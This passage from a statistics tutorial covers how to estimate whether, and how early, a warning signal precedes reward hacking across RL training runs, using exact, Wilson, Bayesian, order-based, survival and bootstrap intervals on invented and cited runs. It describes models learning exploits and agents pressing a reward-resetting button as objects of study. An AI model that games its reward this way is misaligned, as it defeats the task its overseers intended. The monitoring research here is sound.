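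The most striking group, with a high signal and little current hacking, may come from even fewer runs. The nine groups average about 22 checkpoints each, and a run might spend only a short part of its training in that state. One or two unusual runs could have supplied most of the group's checkpoints.

The lead of about 40 steps raises a similar problem. It comes from averaged curves, and Beigi and colleagues report neither the number of runs or seeds nor the lead in any single run. A lead between averaged curves can differ greatly from the leads in the individual runs, as an example with two invented runs shows.

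In both runs, the signal and the hack rate each jump from 0 to 0.8. The alarm threshold is 0.35 and the onset threshold is 0.5. In run A, the hack rate jumps at step 100 and the signal at step 110. In run B, the hack rate jumps at step 200 and the signal at step 210. The signal is therefore 10 steps late in both runs.

| | Run A | Run B | Averaged curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm step | 110 | 210 | 110 |
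| Onset step | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Lead time | −10 | −10 | +90 |

At step 110, the signal is 0.8 in run A and still 0 in run B, so its average rises to 0.4 and crosses the alarm threshold. The average hack rate is also 0.4, but it doesn't reach its own threshold of 0.5 until run B starts hacking at step 200. The averaged curves therefore show the signal leading hacking by 90 steps, even though it did not precede hacking in either run.

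This distortion is probably small for Beigi and colleagues, because their two thresholds are similar fractions of the final levels. The signal's threshold is 0.35 and its final level is about 0.77, while the hack rate's threshold is 0.25 and its final level is about 0.65. The unknown spread of the leads is a more serious problem, because the signal could lead by 40 steps on average without coming first in most runs.

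The choice of threshold also matters, although Beigi and colleagues call their 0.35 threshold "descriptive" and report that the signal still comes first at nearby values. The size of the lead depends heavily on what they measure. When they scored the three parts of the signal separately with a threshold of 0.25, the model's ability to judge its own solutions crossed it at about step 27, its ability to predict the proxy tests at about step 47, and its ability to explain an exploit at about step 103. With an onset at step 164, the leads are 137, 117 and 61 steps.

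The results still support the more limited claim that, under this recipe, the signal rose well before the hack rate on average. Other evidence connects the two without relying on timing. When the team removed the patterns of internal activity associated with the signal, the hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy without an evaluator fell only from 61 to 59 percent.

In a further experiment, the team made three copies of the model from about step 180 and left a different exploit open in each. In all three, the signal came first, with the model's ability to explain the exploit rising 12, 15 or 17 steps before its use did. But the copies shared their first 180 steps of training, so they are not fully independent runs. Together, these findings are a good reason to test the signal on a known number of separate runs. They do not show in what share of runs the signal comes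 first, so a team that repeats the recipe can't tell how likely that is.

### Prompts are not runs either

Reusing prompts can inflate the apparent sample size, just as counting checkpoints can. In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) analyzed small language models trained on a reward learned from human preferences. Each row of data compares the responses to one prompt at two successive checkpoints, and counts as reward hacking if the learned reward rose while the score from an outside language-model judge fell. The 1,920 rows cover only 64 different prompts.

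Hacking was most common in the setting with no penalty for drifting away from the starting model, where 37 of 256 rows (14.5 percent) were hacks, with a 95 percent bootstrap interval of 10.2 to 18.8 percent. The 256 rows match 64 prompts times four pairs of checkpoints, apparently from a single training run. The bootstrap resampled rows, so it treated them as independent. The usual formula for 256 independent yes-or-no results gives almost the same interval, 10.1 to 18.8 percent.

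That interval describes how much the result might change with other rows from the same run. It does not account for variation between seeds. Estimating that variation would require resampling whole runs, and one run is not enough. Abahana acknowledges that the intervals "do not replace seed sensitivity" and recommends repeating the training with at least three seeds.

The problem affects the comparison between training methods. Subtracting a penalty for the reward model's uncertainty reduced the share of hacks to 11.3 or 10.9 percent, depending on the size of the penalty. The intervals for these reductions include zero even when the rows are treated as independent. Allowing for differences between runs would probably widen the intervals.

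Abahana also trained a model to predict which rows would become hacks, using only measurements from the earlier checkpoint. Given one random row that became a hack and one that did not, the model scores the hack higher 82 percent of the time. But Abahana split the rows into training and test sets at random, so rows from the same prompt or run could appear in both. More than half of the prompts produced hacks repeatedly, so the model may have learned to recognize those prompts or patterns specific to particular runs.

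Even in this favourable test, about five in six warnings were false. The reported rates imply that the model flagged about 180 of the 576 test rows, including 30 of the 38 hacks.

Row-level data still help locate a problem. In 3 of the 12 settings, Abahana found hacks on individual prompts that did not show up in the averages over all prompts. But to find out whether the predictor would work on the next run, a team would have to train it on some runs and test it on others.

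## Estimating how often the signal comes first

Ten of the twelve invented runs hacked, and the signal came before hacking in nine of those ten. Several methods can turn this count into a range for how often the signal would come first among all the hacking runs the recipe could produce. Their ranges differ most for small perfect records, such as five out of five, which are also the records most likely to persuade people that a signal works.

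Let p be the true share led, n the number of hacking runs, and x the number of those in which the signal led. If the runs are independent and the signal has the same chance of leading in each, x follows a binomial distribution:

P(x) = C(n, x) × p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x),

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x runs out of n. Separate seeds of one recipe fit these assumptions well. Checkpoints from one run do not, and neither do runs pooled from recipes in which the signal works differently.

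### Why the usual formula fails

The usual interval for a proportion, called the Wald interval, is the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(share × (1 − share)/n). If the signal led in every run, the observed share is 1 and the standard error is 0, because the formula estimates uncertainty from the variation in the sample and there is none. The interval then contains only 100 percent, which would imply that even three runs are enough to prove that the signal always leads.

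The formula also works poorly for near-perfect records. For 9 out of 10, it gives an interval of 71 to 109 percent. If the true share is 90 percent and a team has ten hacking runs, the interval contains the true share only 65 percent of the time, mainly because 35 percent of such samples are perfect records.

More runs do not always improve the formula's coverage. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the coverage for a true share of one half, where the formula should work best. It was 95.1 percent with 17 observations but only 91.9 percent with 40. Coverage fluctuates because x can only be a whole number. They conclude that nobody should use the formula.

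### The exact interval

Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published a safer method in 1934. The lower limit of their interval is the value of p that gives a 2.5 percent chance of a result at least as good as the observed one, and the upper limit is the value that gives the same chance of a result at least as bad. Statisticians call the interval exact because it uses the binomial distribution instead of a bell curve.

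For a perfect record the calculation takes one line. The probability that the signal leads in all n runs is p^n, so the lower limit solves p^n = 0.025, which gives

p = 0.025^(1/n).

When the signal comes first in every run, the lower limit of the exact 95 percent confidence interval for how often it comes first is 0.48 for five runs, 0.69 for ten and 0.83 for twenty. The upper limit is 1. Five out of five is therefore compatible with a signal that comes first in slightly less than half of all runs, and three out of three with one that comes first in 29 percent.

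### The Wilson interval

Edwin Wilson's interval, from 1927, keeps the bell curve but repairs the standard error. It takes each candidate value of p in turn, calculates the standard error that p would imply, and keeps the candidate if the observed share lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. After a perfect record, a candidate stays in if

1 − p ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Squaring both sides and dividing by 1 − p leaves n(1 − p) ≤ 3.84p, so the lower limit is n/(n + 3.84). That is 0.57 for five runs, 0.72 for ten and 0.84 for twenty. For any other record, with z = 1.96, the limits are

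(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4).

The midpoint of this interval is the share the team would get by adding about two successes and two failures to its data, so it is closer to one half than the observed share is.

### Bayesian intervals

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which values of p seemed plausible before the runs, and updates it with the data. If the prior is right, p lies in the resulting interval with the stated probability. People often wrongly interpret confidence intervals this way.

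The simplest prior, the uniform prior, treats every value of p as equally likely. After a perfect record, it gives a lower limit of 0.025^(1/(n + 1)), the same as the exact formula would give with one more successful seed. The Jeffreys prior, a common default, is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which gives more weight to values near 0 and 1. It gives a 20 percent chance that the signal leads in more than nine runs out of ten, compared with 10 percent under the uniform prior. After x successes in n runs, the Jeffreys prior updates to a beta distribution with parameters x + ½ and n − x + ½, and software can compute the limits.

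| Hacking runs, signal led in all | Usual formula | Exact | Wilson | Bayesian, uniform prior | Bayesian, Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

The table lists lower limits, and every upper limit is 1. With five runs, switching between two defensible priors moves the lower limit by 8 points, so a Bayesian interval without a stated prior is hard to interpret. Neither prior reflects how many proposed signals turn out to be worthless, so a team that has watched several fail could reasonably choose a more sceptical prior.

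### Choosing between them

The exact interval's coverage is at least 95 percent whatever the true share is, and often higher. With ten runs and a true share of 90 percent, its coverage is 98.7 percent, compared with 93.0 percent for the Wilson interval. Brown and colleagues call the exact interval "wastefully conservative" and recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of up to 40. In a follow-up, *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002) found that these two intervals are also shorter on average than the usual interval, except when the true share is near 0 or 1.

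Several statisticians objected in comments printed with the 2001 paper. Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta argued that it is much less serious for intervals to contain the true value too often than too rarely. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" They favoured newer methods that still guarantee the stated coverage but give shorter intervals than Clopper and Pearson's. Brown and colleagues replied that most statistical models are only approximately true, so one can usually promise only approximate 95 percent coverage. They conceded that the binomial model is sometimes an exception. It probably is for independent seeds of one recipe, so their argument is weaker here.

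The exact interval has a further advantage for a warning signal. A team deciding whether to rely on the signal cares mainly about the lower limit, because a lower limit that is too high makes the signal look more dependable than it is. The debate is mostly about total coverage, which counts an interval that lies too low as just as bad as one that lies too high.

The Wilson interval's worst failures are fairly harmless by this standard. With ten runs, its coverage drops to about 84 percent when the true share is just above 98 percent. It fails there when the signal, by bad luck, doesn't come first in one or more runs, and the interval then underestimates the true share.

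Perfect records carry the opposite risk. Suppose the true share is just below a method's lower limit for a perfect record. Under the exact method, the chance of still getting a perfect record is 2.5 percent by construction. Under the Wilson method, it is 5.8 percent with five runs, 3.9 percent with ten and 3.0 percent with twenty. Under the Jeffreys prior, it is between 8 and 10 percent for all three. Brown and colleagues noticed this weakness of the Jeffreys interval, and their corrected version uses the exact limit for a perfect record.

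The exact interval is the better choice when overclaiming is the worse mistake, for example when a team will leave runs unattended unless the alarm goes off. The Wilson interval works well for describing results, especially in a chart that compares many recipes, where intervals that are all somewhat too wide would hide real differences. A Bayesian interval suits a team that has a prior it is willing to defend. The choice between exact and Wilson hardly matters with twenty or more runs, but with five it moves the lower limit by 9 percentage points, so the team should choose before seeing the results and always report the raw count.

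### The invented runs

| Quantity | Count | Exact 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal led | 9 of 10 | 0.555 to 0.998 | 0.596 to 0.982 |
| Signal led by at least 20 steps | 8 of 10 | 0.444 to 0.975 | 0.490 to 0.943 |
| Signal led by at least 30 steps | 6 of 10 | 0.262 to 0.878 | 0.313 to 0.832 |
| Alarm sounded in a run without hacking | 1 of 2 | 0.013 to 0.987 | 0.095 to 0.905 |

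The signal probably leads in more than half of hacking runs, but a signal that leads in only two thirds of runs could easily lead in nine out of ten by chance. If the team needs 20 steps to respond, it is no longer certain that the signal leads by enough in more than half of runs.

A single run has a large effect on these limits, which is another reason to fix the rules in advance. In run 6, the only failure, the alarm came six steps late. If a slightly different onset rule had turned that run into a success, the record would have been ten out of ten and the exact lower limit would have risen from 0.555 to 0.69.

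The false alarm rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 99 percent. Even with no false alarms in two runs, the exact upper limit would be 84 percent, and with none in ten it would be 31 percent. A recipe that nearly always leads to hacking produces few runs without it. The team could create more by closing the loophole in the reward, but those runs would follow a different recipe, and the alarm might behave differently in them.

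### Fifty seeds

Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, give a good example of how to report a proportion. They trained agents in simulated worlds where a hidden sequence of events permanently changes how the world behaves. In one of them, a patient begins to recover only after the agent has visited certain gene sites in the right order. Although the study is not about reward hacking, they scored each run on a similar yes-or-no outcome, whether the trained agent triggers the change in most of its test episodes.

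With their method, all 50 seeds did so. The Wilson interval, which they describe as an interval for what a new training seed would do, is 92.9 to 100 percent. The exact interval also starts at 92.9 percent, so with 50 seeds, the choice of interval makes no practical difference.

A simpler agent that received no information about the hidden sequence triggered the change in 42.2 percent of 2,500 test episodes. The rate differed between seeds, and half of the 50 seeds triggered the change in most episodes. This gives a Wilson interval of 37 to 63 percent for the probability that a new seed would do the same. Corazza and colleagues plot the two quantities separately and say which one counts seeds.

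### Seven out of seven, or seven out of eight

Counts of which event came first in each run are rare in this field. Metoyer (2026) provides one in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, a study of agents that had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. The agents earned reward for reaching the goal and for relieving three artificial "needs" that grew over time. Metoyer added a button that reset all the needs at once but didn't help with the task. Across four settings with 20 seeds each, agents learned the task in only 2 of the 80 runs with the button, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

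Metoyer predicted in advance that button pressing would rise before success at the task declined. Pressing counted as having risen once it took up about 19 percent of steps, compared with the 14 percent expected from random actions. Success counted as having declined if it had reached at least 10 percent of episodes and then fallen to half its peak or less. In all seven runs where both events could be timed, the rise came first. This compares tampering with the decline it appears to cause, so the rise is not quite a precursor of hacking, but the same statistics apply.

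For a signal that comes first in seven out of seven runs, the exact interval for the true share is 0.59 to 1 and the Wilson interval is 0.65 to 1. The prediction would have counted as correct if the observed share was above 0.8, a much weaker requirement than showing that the true share is above 0.8. With seven runs, a signal that leads 70 percent of the time would pass that test about one time in three.

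The denominator is also open to question. The per-run results include an eighth run in which success declined but pressing never rose enough to count. A team relying on the button would have had no warning in that run, so it is a failure under the definition of share led. Including it makes the record seven out of eight and widens the exact interval to 0.47 to 0.997.

Six of the seven successes and the one failure come from a single setting. For a new run in that setting, the relevant record is six successes in seven runs, with an exact interval of 0.42 to 0.996 for the success rate.

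The signal looks worse on false alarms. In three other runs, success reached 10 percent and never declined by this rule, yet pressing rose in all three, including the two that learned the task. Three out of three gives an exact interval of 0.29 to 1 for the false alarm rate. In all ten runs where pressing rose and success reached 10 percent, the rise came within the first 61,440 of 2 million steps. A rise that early will precede almost any decline, so coming first does not show that it is more informative than the step count.

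### A perfect score from one exploit-trained model

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, reports a perfect score for a signal meant to predict which kinds of exploit a model will learn. The team fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter model on exploit solutions to programming problems, then tested it on other types of exploit. At each checkpoint, they started the model's reasoning with a few words that tend to lead to an exploit, measured how often one followed, and corrected for how unlikely the model was to write those words itself. This technique, importance sampling, can estimate the rate of behaviour too rare to observe directly.

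Early in training, the estimates were too low by factors of hundreds to about 100,000, but their trend was more useful. The team used the slope over the first few checkpoints to predict whether each type of exploit would eventually appear in more than 10 percent of answers. The area under the curve (AUC) was 1.00, which means that every type that emerged had a higher score than every type that did not.

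The 16 predictions covered 6 types that emerged and 10 that did not, which makes 60 pairs with one from each group. All 6 that emerged came from the one model trained on exploits. Of the 10 that did not, 2 came from that model and 8 from control models trained on unrelated data. (The write-up mentions one control model in one place and two in another.) In 48 of the 60 pairs, then, the signal only had to distinguish the exploit-trained model from a control. EleutherAI acknowledges that this probably made the task too easy.

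How impressive the perfect score is depends on what counts as an independent unit:

| Unit | What a perfect ranking requires | Chance with random scores |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 predictions | 6 positives above 10 negatives | 1 in 8,008 |
| 8 exploit types in the exploit-trained model | 6 positives above 2 negatives | 1 in 28 |
| Training runs | 1 exploit-trained run above 1 or 2 controls | 1 in 2 or 1 in 3 |

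The middle row is the most interesting because it compares exploits within the same model. But it depends on only two negatives, and all eight types share one training run, so anything peculiar to that run affected them all. The only evidence on whether the signal would rank exploits correctly in the next run is one success in one run, which gives an exact interval of 0.025 to 1 for the success rate.

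The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning, so the model was shown exploits and did not have to discover them through reward. EleutherAI acknowledges that it has not tested reinforcement learning runs in which the same training sometimes produces hacking and sometimes does not.

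## Estimating how early the signal comes

A signal that nearly always comes before hacking can still leave too little time to act, so a team also needs to estimate the lead time. The mean lead is the most familiar summary, but its confidence interval depends on the shape of the distribution, which can't be determined from a few runs. The median and low percentiles need fewer assumptions and can include runs in which the alarm never sounded. Bootstrap methods can give intervals for all of these, but they also have problems when there are few runs.

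### The mean lead

The ten leads in the invented set have a mean of 41.0 steps and a standard deviation of 29.6, so the standard error is 29.6/√10, or about 9.4. The 95 percent t-interval is

41.0 ± 2.26 × 9.4, or 19.8 to 62.2 steps.

The multiplier 2.26 comes from Student's t distribution for ten observations. It is larger than the usual 1.96 because the standard deviation is an estimate, and estimates from small samples tend to be too low. Colas and colleagues show that with five runs drawn from a normal distribution, the estimate is about 6 percent too low on average and 40 percent too low in a moderately unlucky sample.

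If the leads follow a bell curve, the t-interval has exactly 95 percent coverage with two or more runs, but it is extremely wide when there are very few. Its typical width is about 18 standard deviations with two runs, 5 with three, 3.2 with four and 1.4 with ten. For leads with a standard deviation of 30 steps, three runs would typically give an interval about 150 steps wide.

### What skew and clusters do to the t-interval

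Lead times may not follow a bell curve. If the alarm comes at about the same step in every run but some runs take much longer to discover the exploit, most leads will be moderate and a few very long. The skewness, γ, measures this asymmetry. It is the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation. It equals 0 for a symmetric distribution and 2 for the exponential distribution, which describes the wait for an event that is equally likely at every moment.

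The statistician Art Owen (2025), in *Coverage errors for Student's t confidence intervals*, derived a formula for how far the coverage of a 95 percent t-interval departs from 95 percent. With n runs, the error is approximately

(0.016κ − 0.25γ²)/n,

where κ, the kurtosis, measures how heavy the tails are compared with those of a bell curve. Skewness does most of the damage, because its coefficient is about fifteen times as large and it enters as a square. Heavy tails alone slightly raise the coverage.

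For ten observations from an exponential distribution, where κ is 6, the formula predicts coverage of about 86 percent. The formula is meant for large samples, and its prediction is too low here. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (Owen, 2025) reports coverage of 90.0 percent in simulations. The t-interval did well on symmetric data, even with heavy tails.

The interval also misses mostly on one side. When a few leads are very long, a small sample often contains none of them, so its mean is too low, its standard deviation is too small, and the interval is too low and narrow to reach the true mean. Hesterberg (2014) explains in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* that a good interval would therefore extend further toward the long tail, although many people instinctively discount extreme values. Hesterberg estimates that an exponential population requires about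 5,000 observations before the t-interval's miss rate on each side is close to the intended 2.5 percent.

For a warning signal, the direction of the skew matters more than its size. If a few leads are very long, the interval usually errs by understating the mean lead, which is the safer mistake. But if a few alarms come very late, a sample without any of them makes the signal look better than it is. The ten invented leads have a skewness of only 0.24, which is weak evidence against a larger skew because samples of ten from a normal distribution often have a skewness of 0.6 in either direction.

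Runs that fall into clusters are a worse problem. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes earlier evidence that language models of the same size, differing only in their initial weights, either solve certain tasks reliably or fail completely. In its own experiments on models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten initializations per size, such abilities also appeared suddenly and at random points during training. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) attributes such clusters to competition inside the network. In the case it studied, learning the format of multiple-choice questions competed with learning to model ordinary text. Neither study measured warnings of reward hacking, but a signal that depends on the model acquiring some ability could come early in runs that acquire it before the exploit spreads and late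 in the others.

Suppose the lead is close to 60 steps in 80 percent of runs and close to −40 in the rest, so that the true mean is 40. Five runs will all come from the larger cluster 33 percent of the time (0.8^5). If their standard deviation is 5 steps, the t-interval is then 54 to 66, which is narrow but excludes the true mean. Across repeated samples of five runs, the t-interval contains the true mean only about two thirds of the time. The mean is also a poor summary, because no run has a lead anywhere near 40 steps. A plot of the individual leads is easy to make and would show the clusters if the sample contained both.

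### An interval for the median

The median has an interval that works for any shape of distribution. By definition, a run's lead is equally likely to fall above or below the true median. The chance that all n leads fall above it is (1/2)^n, and the chance that all fall below it is the same. In every other case, the median lies between the smallest and the largest lead, so these two values enclose it with probability

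1 − 2 × (1/2)^n.

With five runs, the range from the lowest to the highest value has a 93.75 percent chance of containing the true median, just short of 95 percent. Reaching 95 percent takes at least six runs, which give 96.9 percent.

With more runs, the team can use a narrower interval than the one from the smallest lead to the largest. The second smallest lead exceeds the true median only if at most one lead falls below the median. With ten runs, the probability of that is (1 + 10)/1,024, or 1.07 percent, because there is one way for no leads to fall below the median and ten ways for exactly one to do so. The second largest lead is equally likely to fall below the median, so the second and ninth values enclose the median with probability 97.9 percent. In order, the invented leads are −6, 13, 21, 29, 34, 42, 48, 61, 75 and 93 steps. Their median is 38 steps, and the interval is 13 to 75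 steps.

| Hacking runs | Leads that form the interval, in order of size | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1st and 3rd | 75.0% |
| 5 | 1st and 5th | 93.8% |
| 6 | 1st and 6th | 96.9% |
| 10 | 2nd and 9th | 97.9% |
| 12 | 3rd and 10th | 96.1% |
| 20 | 6th and 15th | 95.9% |

A team can't get exactly 95 percent coverage, because it has to choose whole positions in the list. With ten runs, the next narrower choice is the third and eighth values, which give an interval of 21 to 61 steps but only 89.1 percent coverage. Ties are common if the team measures the hack rate only every 20 steps, but they can only raise the coverage. The method still requires independent runs of one recipe.

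No comparable interval exists for the mean. Owen cites a 1956 theorem by Bahadur and Savage, which implies that without limits on the distribution, an interval that guarantees coverage for the mean is too wide to be useful. A very rare, very large value can shift the mean by any amount and still be absent from almost every sample. In a 400-step run, leads must lie between about −400 and 400, so Hoeffding's inequality, a standard guarantee for bounded data, does give a valid interval. But for ten runs, that interval is the sample mean plus or minus 344 steps.

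### How much warning to count on

Suppose again that a team needs 20 steps to review a run. Two of the ten runs gave less warning than that, even though the t-interval for the mean starts at 19.8 steps. An extra 50 steps of warning in one run can't make up for a warning that came too late in another, so a low percentile is a safer guide than the mean.

Low percentiles are harder to estimate than the median because few runs fall near them. The probability that all ten leads lie above the true 20th percentile is 0.8^10, or 10.7 percent. The smallest lead, −6, is therefore a lower limit for the 20th percentile with only 89 percent confidence, and any other lead in the sample would give less. Reaching 95 percent confidence would take 14 hacking runs for the 20th percentile and 29 for the 10th. A two-sided interval for the 20th percentile, from the smallest lead to the fifth smallest, runs from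 −6 to 34 steps with 86 percent coverage, so it is unclear from these data whether 80 percent of hacking runs would give the team its 20 steps.

If we assume a normal distribution, the 95 percent lower limit for the 20th percentile is roughly −9 steps, even with ten runs. But that limit depends on the shape of the lower tail, where ten runs provide the least evidence.

A new run can have a shorter lead than any earlier run, so the smallest observed lead is not a guaranteed minimum. A team might plan a 30-step review because five runs all had leads of at least 30 steps. If the next run comes from the same recipe, each of the six runs is equally likely to have the shortest lead, so the new run has a 1 in 6 chance of having it. With ten earlier runs, the chance is 1 in 11.

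The smallest observed lead gives a lower bound on the share of all hacking runs with leads at least that long. With 97.5 percent confidence, that share is at least 48 percent if the team observed five runs and 69 percent if it observed ten, the same exact limits as for a perfect record. The team can choose this cut-off after seeing the data because the calculation already allows for using the smallest value. The bound does not limit how bad the remaining runs can be, so the next alarm could come 10 steps late or 200.

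### Hacking runs in which the alarm never sounds

The alarm eventually sounded in all ten hacking runs in the example. Suppose the team trains another run, in which hacking starts at step 150 and the alarm has not sounded when training ends at step 400. This run has no lead-time value, so software that skips missing values will leave it out, and the mean will stay at 41.0 steps even though the signal failed to detect the hacking during training.

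The run should count as a miss, which lowers the share of runs in which the signal led from 9 of 10 to 9 of 11. It should also be ranked last, since its exact lead is unknown but must be below −250 steps. The median of the eleven runs is the sixth value, 34 steps, and the second and tenth values give an interval of −6 to 75 steps with 98.8 percent coverage. Because the smallest lead is now the miss, the data no longer provide a useful lower limit for the 20th percentile.

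There is no satisfactory way to include this run in the mean. If the team enters −250, the mean lead falls to 14.5 steps. If the same run had continued to step 1,000 without an alarm, the entry would be −850 and the mean −40. The signal would be no worse, but the mean would be more than 50 steps lower because the team trained for longer. A team that wants to report a mean should describe it as the mean among runs with an alarm and give the number of misses beside it.

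### Runs that end before hacking starts

Medical researchers often face censoring, because some patients are still well when a study ends. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains the usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimate. This estimate has also been used in computing, for example in *Too much information*, a study of programs that solve logic problems, where some runs would have taken too long to finish.

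The method estimates the share of runs that have not started hacking by each step. At each step where a run starts hacking, the method calculates the share of runs still under observation that get past that step without starting to hack, then multiplies these shares together.

Suppose that in five runs of a recipe, three start hacking, at steps 120, 160 and 200. The other two end without having started hacking, one at step 140 because a machine fails and the other at step 300, the planned end.

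| Onset step | Runs still observed and not hacking just before | Share that get past this step | Estimated share not yet hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 5 | 4/5 | 0.80 |
| 160 | 3 | 2/3 | 0.80 × 2/3 = 0.53 |
| 200 | 2 | 1/2 | 0.53 × 1/2 = 0.27 |

The run that stopped at step 140 counts at step 120, because the team saw it get past that point, but not at step 160. The estimated median onset is step 200, the first step at which the share falls to one half or below.

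Two common shortcuts give an earlier answer, a median onset of 160. Dropping both censored runs leaves onsets at 120, 160 and 200, but discards the evidence that those runs went 140 and 300 steps without hacking. Using each censored run's last step as its onset gives 120, 140, 160, 200 and 300, but treats the failed run as if it had started hacking at 140, the earliest possible moment.

The same shortcuts affect the twelve invented runs, two of which had no onset by step 400. Because both lasted beyond every observed onset, the Kaplan–Meier estimate is the share of all twelve runs not yet hacking, and it reaches one half at step 163. Dropping the two runs gives a median of 151.5 and a mean of 151. Using step 400 as their onset gives a median of 165.5, close to the Kaplan–Meier figure, but raises the mean to 193. If the team had trained for 1,000 steps and the two runs still had no onset,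 using step 1,000 would have given a mean of 293.

Kaplan–Meier estimates from a few runs are very uncertain. *Some considerations in the design and interpretation of antimalarial drug trials* states that Greenwood's formula, the usual one for their variance, gives values that are too small. It describes an alternative that uses an effective sample size, calculated by dividing the number of runs still not hacking just after the onset by the estimated share not yet hacking. At step 160 in the five-run example, this is 2/0.53, or 3.75 runs. With that sample size, the Wilson formula gives an interval of 16 to 87 percent for that share.

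This kind of interval applies to one step chosen in advance. Searching the whole curve for an interesting step requires wider limits. In a simulation with 200 cases, *Confidence bands in survival analysis* found that ordinary 95 percent limits contained the entire true curve only 38.8 percent of the time.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate also assumes that the reason a run ended is unrelated to when it would have started hacking. Ending at a planned last step satisfies this assumption, and a machine failure usually does. Stopping a run because its alarm sounded or its rollouts looked suspicious violates it, because this removes the runs most likely to hack soon, which makes the estimated onset too late. Clark and colleagues describe the same problem in medical trials, when patients leave because the drug is harming them.

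Censoring affects lead times as well as onsets. If all twelve runs had ended at step 150, only five would have started hacking, and the mean lead would have fallen from 41.0 steps to 27.8. Runs with long leads tend to start hacking later, so ending training early excludes them first. Reports of lead times therefore need to include the length of training.

The same method can estimate how long after an alarm hacking will start. The team counts steps from the alarm and uses every run that was not yet hacking at that point. In the example, these are the nine runs in which the signal came first and run 11, which the team watched for 190 steps after its alarm without seeing hacking start. The estimated share of runs not yet hacking falls to half at 42 steps after the alarm. The team can include run 11 without deciding whether it would eventually have hacked.

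### The last-step convention in SimHack

Deng and colleagues summarize onsets by the median and the 20th percentile. Using the last training step as the onset for runs that never reach it (censored runs) distorts these summaries much less than it would distort a mean. If all runs of a recipe have the same length and fewer than half are censored, the median of an odd number of runs is unaffected. If more than half are censored, the median equals the last step, and two groups of runs can appear to agree perfectly although nobody knows when hacking would have started in most of them.

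This may explain why the five-run estimate had no error for the recipe with the lower learning rate. The simulator's error in the median onset was also zero for that recipe, and so were both methods' errors in the 20th percentile. Under the most common way of calculating percentiles, a single real run with an earlier onset would have changed the 20th percentile of its group of five and produced a nonzero error. The simplest explanation is that none of the ten runs reached onset, which is plausible because a lower learning rate changes the model less at each step and the larger model's runs averaged only about 190 steps.

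This is an inference, because Deng and colleagues do not report how many runs of each recipe reached onset. They plan to release the dataset, which would let anyone check this by counting the runs of this recipe in which the hack rate reached one half. If there are none, the zero means that both methods correctly predicted no onset during training, but it does not measure how precisely they can predict when onset occurs. Without this recipe, the simulator's average error in the median onset would rise from 11.3 to 12.9 percent. The correlations between predicted and actual rankings of the recipes would probably fall too, because a recipe that never reaches onset is easy to rank last.

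## When the bootstrap can be trusted with few runs

The bootstrap needs only a way to calculate the statistic, so it can produce an interval for a mean lead, a median onset or the ratio of the two without the separate formulas that the exact, t and order-based intervals need. This has made it popular in reinforcement learning. But its most common form gives intervals that are too narrow when there are fewer than about twenty runs, and intervals with no width when the signal led in every run. Some of the best evidence in its favour comes from averages over dozens of tasks, where it works much better than for a single recipe.

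### The percentile bootstrap, step by step

For n runs, the percentile bootstrap works as follows:

1. Draw n runs at random from the n observed runs, with replacement, so that some runs appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Calculate the statistic, such as the mean lead, for this resample.
3. Repeat the first two steps many times, typically 10,000.
4. Sort the 10,000 results and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the limits of the 95 percent interval.

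For the ten invented leads, this gives a mean lead of about 24 to 59 steps. The t-interval is 20 to 62.

According to the lecture notes *The Bootstrap*, this procedure uses the sample in place of the population and a limited number of resamples in place of all possible ones. Drawing more resamples can make the error from the second approximation arbitrarily small, but only more runs can reduce the error from the first. With 10,000 resamples, about 250 results lie beyond each limit, so a million resamples would give almost the same interval.

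The interval is too narrow for two reasons. The observed leads lie closer to their own mean than to the population mean, so resampling from them gives a variance that is too small by a factor of (n − 1)/n. The percentiles also correspond roughly to a multiplier of 1.96, although a small sample needs the larger multiplier from Student's t distribution. For five runs, the width compared with that of the t-interval is about

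√0.8 × 1.96/2.78 = 0.63.

The next table gives the same comparison for other numbers of runs. The coverage figures are approximate and assume that leads follow a bell curve.

| Runs | Distinct resamples | Width compared with the t-interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 37% | 75% |
| 5 | 126 | 63% | 84% |
| 10 | 92,378 | 82% | 90% |
| 20 | 69 billion | 91% | 93% |
| 50 | 5 × 10^28 | 97% | 94% |

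*RUBRIC* (2026), a study of classifiers for rare categories, cites the fact that five seeds give only 126 distinct bootstrap resamples as a reason why coverage can miss 95 percent. These resamples are not equally likely. The one that contains every run once has a 3.8 percent chance of being drawn, while one that repeats a single run five times has a 0.03 percent chance.

With three runs, the percentile bootstrap is not useful because its 95 percent interval is just the range of the observed leads. A resample repeats the smallest lead three times with probability 1/27, or 3.7 percent. Since this is more than 2.5 percent, the lower limit is the smallest lead, and for the same reason the upper limit is the largest. Three runs with leads of 2, 5 and 60 steps therefore give an interval of 2 to 60, which seems to show that the signal leads on average. The t-interval for the same runs is −59 to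 103, which includes zero. If a signal is equally likely to come before or after hacking, three leads will all have the same sign a quarter of the time, and the percentile interval will then always exclude zero.

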